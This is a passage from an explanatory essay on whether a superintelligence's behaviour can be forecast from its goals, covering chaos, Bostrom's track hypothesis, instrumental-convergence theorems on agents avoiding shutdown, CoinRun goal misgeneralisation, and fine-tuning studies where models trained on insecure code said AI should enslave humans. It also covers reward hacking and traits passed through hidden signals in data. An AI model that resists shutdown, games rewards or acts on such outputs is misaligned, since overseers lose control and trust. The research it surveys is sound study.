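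*Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) notes that "every actuator has its limits". Ashby identified a related limit in the range of available responses. If two disturbances need different responses and a regulator responds to both in the same way, it will get at least one wrong. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives Ashby's conclusion that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to block their effects completely. The heater, for example, cannot cool the room on a hot day, however many watts it can supply.

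This makes the second premise of the goals-only inference less informative than it looks. If "enough power" means enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, it is no surprise that an agent with enough power reaches its goal. Knowing a superintelligence's goal doesn't tell you whether it would have that much power. With a heater, you can check by looking up the coldest night on record, and the weather doesn't adapt to exploit the heater's weaknesses as an opponent would.

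### Is gravity a genius?

A commenter called Nominull objected to the airport example by comparing it to pinball. You can't work out the ball's path off all the bumpers, but you know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent.

This is a good objection to the view that an unpredictable path and a predictable end are enough to show intelligence. Other commenters tried to say what the ball lacks. One noted that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a much bigger drop on the other side. Another suggested raising the hole or putting a barrier around it, and said the ball would then come to rest somewhere else.

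A third reply concerns how we make the forecast. Suppose a ball falls through a board of pegs, dropping left or right at each one. If you know the odds at every peg, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, because both directions lead down, and you don't need to consider where it is "trying" to go. But a weak player can't tell who will win from his odds for each of Kasparov's moves, so he also has to use the knowledge that Kasparov is trying to win.

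William James drew much the same distinction in 1890, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you cover the magnet with a card, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. If you build a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it. James concludes that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not get them to the magnet, while "with the lover it is the end which is fixed".

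So you can tell whether a system is steering toward an outcome or just settling into it by putting something in the way. Flint imagines a ball in a valley, first alone and then with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier halfway down stops the lone ball, but the robot gets the ball over it. Flint regards this as a difference of degree. He counts even the lone ball as a weak optimizing system, because it still reaches the bottom if you push it part of the way back up.

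A thermostat falls between the driver and the ball. If you open a window, it runs the heating for longer, whereas the ball can't adjust to a disturbance. But the thermostat will never shut the window, which a person who felt cold would do.

Flint also asks how easily you can give a system a different target. Changing a few memory cells in the robot could make it push the ball to the top of the valley. Without the robot, you would have to reshape the valley to make the ball roll somewhere else. If a tiny change can redirect all of a powerful system's effort, that is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control the system through its goal, but it is also dangerous because the change could happen by accident.

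### A dozen bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, also uses pinball in an argument about what no amount of intelligence can do. Its simplified table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. The player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

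Suppose you are slightly wrong about the ball's position. It will then hit the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction, and it will leave at a different angle. The gap between where you expect the ball to be and where it is widens all the way to the next disk. For disks of radius R a distance L apart,

error after a bounce ≥ (2L / R) × error before it

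With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If you start with an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it will reach 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A better launcher wouldn't solve this, because at the scale of an atom quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

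Greater precision helps very little. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce. A million times more precision only delays this until the twelfth.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) extend the argument to chaotic systems in general, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their standard example is the weather, where simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. They conclude that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, because an agent that can't predict much better can't plan much better either. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't, and that humans are far from the best possible performance on many other tasks.

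### Catching the ball

Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals typically catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back to the flipper. They keep it away from the parts of the table where it would bounce unpredictably. He takes this as support for his view, since the experts avoid the chaos instead of mastering it.

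Critics on the forum LessWrong thought it refuted him. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion about skill, and quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go literally days without losing a ball. They stop because they get tired. Skill usually consists largely of avoiding situations you can't handle.

Acting repeatedly also reduces how far ahead you need to predict. If you could see Heninger's ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, each bounce would turn an error of 0.1 mm into one of about 0.5 mm, and your nudge would bring it back to 0.1 mm. You would only need to predict one bounce ahead, so the hundredth would be no harder than the first. A comment in the same discussion makes this point about tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research. The plasma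 inside one is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but control systems that aren't very sophisticated hold it in place because they are very fast.

Bechhoefer's example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 3.8 × *x* × (1 − *x*). The results jump around chaotically. The rule leaves one value, about 0.74, unchanged, but the slightest deviation from it grows. A method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990 waits until *x* lands close to 0.74 and then adjusts the 3.8 a little at each step to push *x* back. In Bechhoefer's run, *x* came within 0.02 of the target at step 24 and quickly settled there. The adjustments needed are at most about 0.2. NASA has used related ideas to send spacecraft around the solar system with small thrusters.

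Heninger's limit does hold for a player who launches the ball and then can't touch it. An agent that wanted a dry afternoon on a particular date next year couldn't arrange one with a single well-chosen act today. It would have to keep intervening with something powerful enough to change the weather, or build a roof to keep the rain off.

How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how often it would be in that player's position. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the general argument would apply equally to humans, who achieve a good deal in a chaotic world. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think humans are already close to them.

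Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation, because even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone will respond to what it says. This would give some protection against a single message written in advance, but much less in a conversation, where the system can see how the person responds to each remark before choosing the next.

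## Bostrom's forecast of the far future from values alone

A passenger who trusts his friend to get him to the airport is predicting about an hour ahead. In 1998 Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning to predict the whole future of the space that intelligent life can reach.

Bostrom's comment in an online debate about Vinge's singularity is an early and explicit version of the argument that if you know what a superintelligence values, you can tell where the world will end up. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion on an email list followed in September.

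### A few tracks into the future

Bostrom began by separating three claims that people treated as one when they talked about a singularity: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He doubted the third. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, he pointed out, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

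Bostrom thought people could know quite a lot about the far future because they will build the superintelligence, or perhaps become it, and so ought to be able to influence its values. The superintelligence will have technology powerful enough to make the world fit those values. Predicting what the world will look like therefore requires finding out what the builders will value.

Bostrom expected a fairly short list of candidate values, those that many of the most influential people are reasonably likely to hold at about the time the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines what he called an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value counts as good. If the builders care only about pleasure, the attractor is a universe arranged to contain the most pleasure. Matter throughout the region the superintelligence has colonised would move towards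 that arrangement, perhaps very quickly.

He named this the track hypothesis. It is like boarding a train at a station with only four lines. Once you know which line you are on, you know the terminus, even if you don't know the stops along the way.

The forecast depends on several premises of the goals-only inference, including that the superintelligence keeps its values as it improves. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that existed only to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. The forecast is also more likely to hold if the superintelligence has no equals, which he suspected might be the case.

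In the same comment, Bostrom also made two forecasts that don't require knowing what the agents value. He forecast that the superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economics to explain some of the behaviour of competing agents, if there turned out to be any.

### What a known value leaves open

Bostrom conceded that a superintelligence might have values that nobody intended. In 1998 he thought this would happen only if the builders made a serious mistake. By 2012 he was less comfortable, and thought it was probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

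That change weakens the forecast a good deal. You can predict the future by studying the builders if they usually succeed, but if they often fail, you learn much less from their values and have to include outcomes nobody wanted.

Bostrom's other concession was that, even if the builders make no mistake, we might know that a superintelligence wants to maximise pleasure and still not know what physical structure would contain the most of it. He also accepted that we might be unable to imagine what living in such a future would feel like. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, although we could still usefully predict much of what they do.

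Chess doesn't have this problem, because anyone who knows the rules can look at a final position and see who has won. Someone who forecasts "the universe that contains the most pleasure" might not recognise that universe if she saw it, and she can't say whether there would be any people in it. Her forecast still rules out a great deal, including park benches. But even if the goal fixes everything we care about, as the sixth premise of the goals-only inference has it, we may not be able to tell from the goal how those things will turn out.

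### Fog, and ideas nobody has had yet

Hanson, commenting on Vinge rather than Bostrom, saw no sharp horizon ahead. He thought our view of the future just fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". This view fits the track hypothesis hardly better than it fits Vinge's wall.

Hanson objected in particular to Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly, not because it is merely less intelligent. People can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of computing and of the mind. Hanson pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups also understand things that none of their members do. So he expected people to be able to understand a wide range of minds more capable than their own, though he granted that a greater variety of minds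 would make the future somewhat harder to foresee.

Karl Popper made a more general argument against long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later, because anyone who foresaw a discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), similarly distinguishes prediction, which follows from good explanations we already have, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet.

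This argument resembles Vinge's about superhuman characters, but it concerns future scientists. The chess example partly answers it. A master's opponent can forecast the result of their game without having thought of the master's ideas. Similarly, someone in 1750 who knew how badly people wanted light at night could have forecast bright cities without foreseeing the light bulb.

But if he had also known how badly inventors wanted a perpetual motion machine, and had forecast that they would eventually build one, he would have been wrong. A chess player knows from the rules that checkmate is possible. Outside games, people often don't yet know whether anyone can reach a goal.

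Popper's argument is also a problem for the forecast of values. Bostrom's forecaster has to know what influential people will value when the first superintelligence arrives, and that may depend on what they learn before then.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in 1998, suggested that a forecaster who doesn't know which goals are attainable can start by ruling out what physics and mathematics forbid. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so we have good reason to think that even a superintelligence can't send signals faster than light. In 1982 two groups noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine for copying unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so there may be many more such limits that no one has noticed.

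Nielsen thought a future counts as predictable whenever we have reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was sensible to think he very probably would. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict how politics or the economy would develop after superintelligence, noting that such forecasts are already hard for our own society.

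Vinge conceded some of this. He had suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that weren't. He also described to Hanson a superhuman mind that people might largely understand. Its conscious part would be hardly deeper than a human's, but an enormous amount of unconscious work would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He still leaned towards thinking that such minds are unknowable.

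### Predicting means without knowing ends

By 2012 Bostrom had described three ways to predict what a superintelligence will be motivated to do. One is to ask what goal its designers want it to have, assuming they are competent enough to give it that goal.

Another is inheritance. Suppose engineers scan a person's brain in fine detail and run the copy as software. The copy may want what the person wanted, and may still want some of it after the engineers make it far more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution because the scanning or the later improvements could easily corrupt those values.

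The remaining way, instrumental convergence, doesn't require knowing the goal. Arbital introduces it with a story about explorers who land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting electrical cables. They don't know what it is for, but they can guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently would help with almost anything, from making cars to making computers.

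The explorers reason backwards from the means to the existence of some goal. Bostrom reasons forwards. If nearly every goal calls for energy and materials, then a superintelligence will probably want energy and materials. He gives five means that he expects agents with a wide range of goals to seek:

- survival
- keeping their final goals
- better thinking
- better technology
- more resources

Even an agent with a very modest goal can want a lot of resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing by using the resources and has nothing better to do. This is also why Bostrom could forecast an expanding sphere of colonisation without saying what the colonisers would want. Once a self-copying space probe exists, a single launch could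 eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies.

Bostrom expects this method to work better as agents get smarter, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He uses it to predict outcomes rather than moves. For example, he expects a superintelligence to acquire resources but says it might do so in ways that would never occur to us.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

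Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains the theorem with a small virtual world in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. An even smaller world is enough to show how the argument works.

A robot can switch itself off forever, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. It assigns the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three endings in one of six possible orders, but you don't know which.

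| Value of being off | Value of the kitchen | Value of the garden | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switches off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switches off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stays on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stays on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stays on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stays on |

The robot stays on in four of the six cases, although nothing in the set-up makes it value being on. It can choose between two endings if it stays on and has only one if it doesn't, so its favourite is more often an ending that requires staying on.

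The theorem extends this kind of count to much larger worlds. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it after another action, and that it can't reach either set of futures any other way. If we assign any set of values to the possible states in every order, the first action will be best at least as often as the second, however much the agent discounts the future. Because a switched-off agent has only one future, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid being switched off. They conjecture that agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

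Thorstad thinks we can learn little from the theorem about what real agents will do. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains many states, all as harmless as counting sheep. Suppose it offers the robot ten ways of counting sheep. There are now twelve endings, ten of them in Dreamland. If each ending is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, the robot goes to Dreamland five times out of six.

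Anyone who trusts the counting argument should accept this result, and then the danger is easy to remedy. The natural reply, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is that a clever robot would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But anyone who gives this reply no longer treats every ending as an equally serious candidate, which was the reason for expecting the robot to stay on.

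Even if something is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an agent will do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

### What random desires make likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia is rational, but we know nothing about her desires, so Gallow treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then asks which choices she is more likely to make than if she picked among her options at random.

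He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth the effort of getting. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to make it. If Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she won't stop to invent new technology, because that would delay the milk.

Gallow proves that, given any two plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more plans, though, some are more likely than others to be favoured most, and he finds three tendencies.

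Sia is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages are seldom extreme, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be the best or worst option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia picks the least chancy act about 38% of the time and the most chancy about 29%.

She also tends to make choices that leave her more options later. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will turn down the first one four times out of five.

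In many situations she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, for much the same reason. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose *a*. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires, so if each ending is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three.

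Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, better technology, better thinking or even survival. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. She is more likely to play, because playing opens up more choices.

Gallow posted a draft of this argument from *Instrumental Convergence?* for feedback, and a commenter thought that comparing two whole plans was the wrong test. Two plans can be equally likely to be best even when nearly all of the best plans start the same way.

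Suppose a courier has ten days to reach a house on a road with 90 houses in each direction, and you don't know which house she wants. On foot, she can pass one house a day. If she spends the first day getting a bicycle, she can pass up to ten a day after that. Walking would get her to 20 of the 180 houses in time, and cycling would get her to all of them. "Walk to the third house on the left" and "cycle to the seventieth house on the left" are equally likely to be the plan she needs, as Gallow's proof implies. But for 160 of the houses, every plan that works begins with getting the bicycle.

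Gallow replied that more plans begin by gaining power than don't, but that those plans also leave more to chance. He had no idea which of these opposing tendencies would be stronger in the case the commenter had described. The commenter answered with a version of the case in which chance plays no part and the number of available actions never changes.

If getting the bicycle took nine days, she could cycle past ten houses on the last day, which is no further than she could have walked. So the commenter seems right about worlds where power is easy to get and adds a lot, and Gallow is right that not every decision is like that. Bostrom also acknowledges that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may not find them worth the effort, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the prediction.

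Other commenters objected to the random draw itself. Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other, but an agent would presumably value similar worlds similarly. One commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that real training methods produce. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion, calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

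In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more or less probable. If one situation lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the situation widens the range of results in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually increases an agent's power, because an agent that is still running can always do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed.

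Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A school-leaver choosing between medical school and a conservatoire can't decide just by asking which gives her more power, and an observer who doesn't know what she wants can't use power to predict her choice. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the thesis should work best for the kind of superintelligence Bostrom had in mind in 1998, and less well for weaker systems.

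### From what people can predict to what they can change

Physical limits and convergent means each let us predict something about a superintelligence whose goal we don't know. The conclusion about control needs a separate argument. Its supporters could base one on Bostrom's remark that people have no reason to take an action if nobody can tell what it will lead to. If people can foresee only the results of the superintelligence's goal, choosing that goal may be the only useful thing they can do.

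An action can be worth taking even when you have only a rough idea of the difference it will make. A driver has good reason to wear a seat belt if she knows it makes serious injury less likely, even though she doesn't know whether she will crash, or when, or into what.

Vinge wrote that he didn't know what the future held, but that imagining plausible scenarios could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. One scenario that frightened him was a race between two states to build a military superintelligence, in which each side spied on the other and took bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He also thought a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. People could act on either view without knowing what the machines would want.

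They could also change the options. Adding Dreamland to the robot's world changes what most possible robots do without changing their values. Raising the price of the bicycle would keep more couriers on foot. This is harder with a superintelligence, which may find options that nobody meant to give it, but the difficulty comes from its abilities, not from whether anyone can forecast its every move.

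Some predictable outcomes, however, are the same for all or nearly all goals. A superintelligence can't send signals faster than light, whatever its goal. And if nearly every goal leads an agent to seek resources, replacing one ordinary goal with another won't stop the agent from seeking them. Its makers would have to find an unusual goal, or make resources less useful or harder to get.

A supporter of the track hypothesis could reply that none of these other influences will last. Opening a window in a heated room lets in cold air, but the thermostat soon restores the temperature. Likewise, if a superintelligence is going to fill the universe with park benches, a ten-year delay only makes the benches arrive ten years later.

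That is a good reply if the delay doesn't change the superintelligence's goal. But Bostrom conceded that mistakes can give a superintelligence values nobody intended, and people in a hurry presumably make more mistakes. Ten extra years might therefore determine which values it has and what future follows, and they would also matter a great deal to anyone alive during them.

Builders can influence the future by choosing a superintelligence's goal, even without a full forecast. If they told it to maximise pleasure, for example, they wouldn't know what arrangement of matter they were asking for. If they can reasonably choose a goal with only a rough idea of where it leads, the lack of a full forecast is no reason to give up on slowing a race or limiting what the machine can do.

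## Trained systems whose goals are not known

People who want a machine to maximise pleasure or win at chess must somehow give it that goal. Deep Blue's programmers coded the goal of winning directly from the rules of chess.

Most of today's AI systems get their behaviour from training. A neural network contains a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program scores what the network does and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network. If two different goals would produce the same behaviour throughout training, they get the same score, so the makers can't tell from the score which goal the network has.

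The makers of a trained system choose the score it is trained on, then have to find out what goals the training produced. This is a problem for the third premise of the goals-only inference, that we can know an agent's goal because its makers set it. It is also a problem for Bostrom's forecast from design competence, which relies on that premise.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it couldn't memorise a single route.

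After training, the agent was good at reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This is little evidence that it was even partly trying to get the coin, because a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, often by running into it on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

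If you had known that the makers wanted the agent to get coins and that it was very good at the game, you would have predicted that it would nearly always get the coin. You would have been wrong in about four levels out of ten. Extra skill makes the forecast more reliable with Kasparov, but it wouldn't have helped here, because a better player with the same habit would have run past the coin more reliably. You would have done much better by predicting only that the agent would head for the right-hand end.

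Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its makers rewarded. They distinguish it from a loss of ability, such as when an agent gets confused and wanders about, by comparing two explanations of the path it takes. One says that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other that it is following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". Since nobody knows which goal it might be, the first explanation averages over all the candidates:

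P(path, if the agent has a goal) = the sum, over all candidate goals, of P(goal) × P(path, given that goal)

A similar sum covers all the fixed rules. If the first sum is larger, the path looks goal-directed. The researchers tried this on computer-generated paths across a small grid. They moved the target and generated a path that went efficiently to its old location. The method gave this path a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. It gave a mostly random path a probability of about 7%.

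The same researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for the colour and not the shape. Either goal would have earned the same points in training. An agent that earned points for opening chests learned to collect keys, which were scarce in its training levels. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them.

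Varying the training can prevent much of this. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept relying on the location until the researchers scattered the cheese over a fairly large area. Developers can only vary the training in this way if they have noticed that "get the coin" and "go right" are different goals.

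### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

The CoinRun agent learned from scratch to play one game. A language model such as GPT-4o first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and its developers then train it to be a helpful assistant. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning on one task can also change how the model behaves on other tasks, which may be surprising.

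In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards, more than 80% of the code the model wrote was insecure. It also sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent or illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

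The insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples, for instance to teach a class, and fine-tuned another on secure code. Neither model showed a similar change. The researchers suspect that the change depends on the intention the assistant seems to have in the examples.

Other kinds of training data have had similar effects. Betley and colleagues report that Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced broad misbehaviour by fine-tuning models on reward hacking in harmless tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task properly. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave some harmful answers, especially to questions that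 resembled the training examples.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write number sequences. They discarded any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations or broke their other rules. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misbehave, even though a developer could read every line of that data and find nothing wrong.

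Betley and colleagues don't think these models acquired evil goals. They describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike the behaviour of the CoinRun agent, whose end point you can predict once you know that it goes right. If a model gives harmful answers a fifth of the time, you can expect more harmful answers, but you can't say what state of the world it is working towards, or whether there is one.

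### Do language models have stable goals?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks a similar question on its *Alignment Science Blog*: when AI systems fail, will they be pursuing goals nobody intended, or doing things that serve no goal? The answer depends partly on how hard a model works towards a goal someone gives it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with toy blocks. A model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring their heights with an inaccurate ruler. It could measure as often as it liked. The researchers tested separately how well each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, and used the result to work out how tall a tower it should be able to build. They then calculated:

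goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result from fully using its abilities − result of acting at random)

For example, suppose a tower of random blocks would be 15 cm tall, and the model can build one of 17 cm but builds one of 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, usually because they took too few measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more. Three of its readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm. The ruler's typical error was about 1 cm, so these readings could not reliably show which of the three blocks was tallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved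 scores, but they still fell short.

These models were from early 2025, and much stronger ones exist now. The low scores also have more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring may therefore be pursuing a different goal from the one it was given.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the useless key in 17% of them. 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. Someone who knew only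 the assigned goal would therefore have predicted the result very well, and the route a little less well. On harder grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

None of this shows whether a model has goals of its own that it carries from one task to the next. Researchers have looked for such goals by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models chose more consistently, as if they were developing stable values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) suggests that such claims may be overstated. The researchers found significant inconsistency even in the most capable models they tested, and no sign that more capable models were more consistent in general. Models were more consistent when they had time to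 reason before answering.

Some apparent inconsistency may be harmless. If you ask a model repeatedly whether to save a life in one country or another, and it picks the first country 60% of the time, it may have no strong preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) therefore counts only answers that contradict each other. In its test, a judge sorts many answers to the same question into positions that can't all be true. The leading models did well on this test. Models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, often contradicted themselves. This is another reason not to treat a fine-tuned model's remark about enslaving humans as a statement of its plans.

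A model can also express a steady preference without acting on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this gap across a range of recent models, though it didn't test the newest and most expensive ones. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models and specially trained ones are more consistent, but says that a model's persona still drifts over long conversations and long stretches of independent work.

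Current language models often pursue goals they are given well, but the evidence that they have stable goals of their own is much weaker. That could change, since developers are training models to be more consistent and to persist after setbacks.

### Why watching isn't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that you can't determine what a system wants by watching it, however long you watch, unless you assume something about how rational it is.

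They separate an agent's goal from its planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any goal you care to name, there is some planner that connects them. Here are two explanations of the CoinRun agent:

| Goal | How the agent chooses its actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Get to the right-hand end | Picks the best action for its goal | Runs right |
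| Stay away from the right-hand end | Picks the worst action for its goal | Runs right |

More levels won't help you to choose between the rows, because they predict the same behaviour in every level.

The second row looks absurd, and the obvious response is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first row. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. To turn the first row into the second, you only need to reverse the goal and reverse the planner, which adds very little to the program. An explanation on which the agent has no goal, and a fixed rule tells it what to do, can be simpler than either. (This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one.)

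It doesn't matter which row is right if you want to predict what this agent will do in more levels of the same kind, but it does if somebody improves the agent's planning. The agent in the first row will then reach the right-hand end even faster, while the agent in the second row will start running left. Forecasting what a superintelligence will do involves the same step, because the forecaster starts with a goal and predicts what would happen if the agent became extremely good at achieving it.

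A less far-fetched possibility is that the CoinRun agent wants the coin but mistakenly believes that coins are always on the right. If so, it should change its behaviour once it learns that they aren't.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how people think, because they manage to work out what others want. If we assume that an agent is reasonably competent, experiments can rule out some goals. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall by making a wall that it could run through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, which favours "move right". But such an experiment can only decide between goals that somebody has thought of.

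### Looking inside the network

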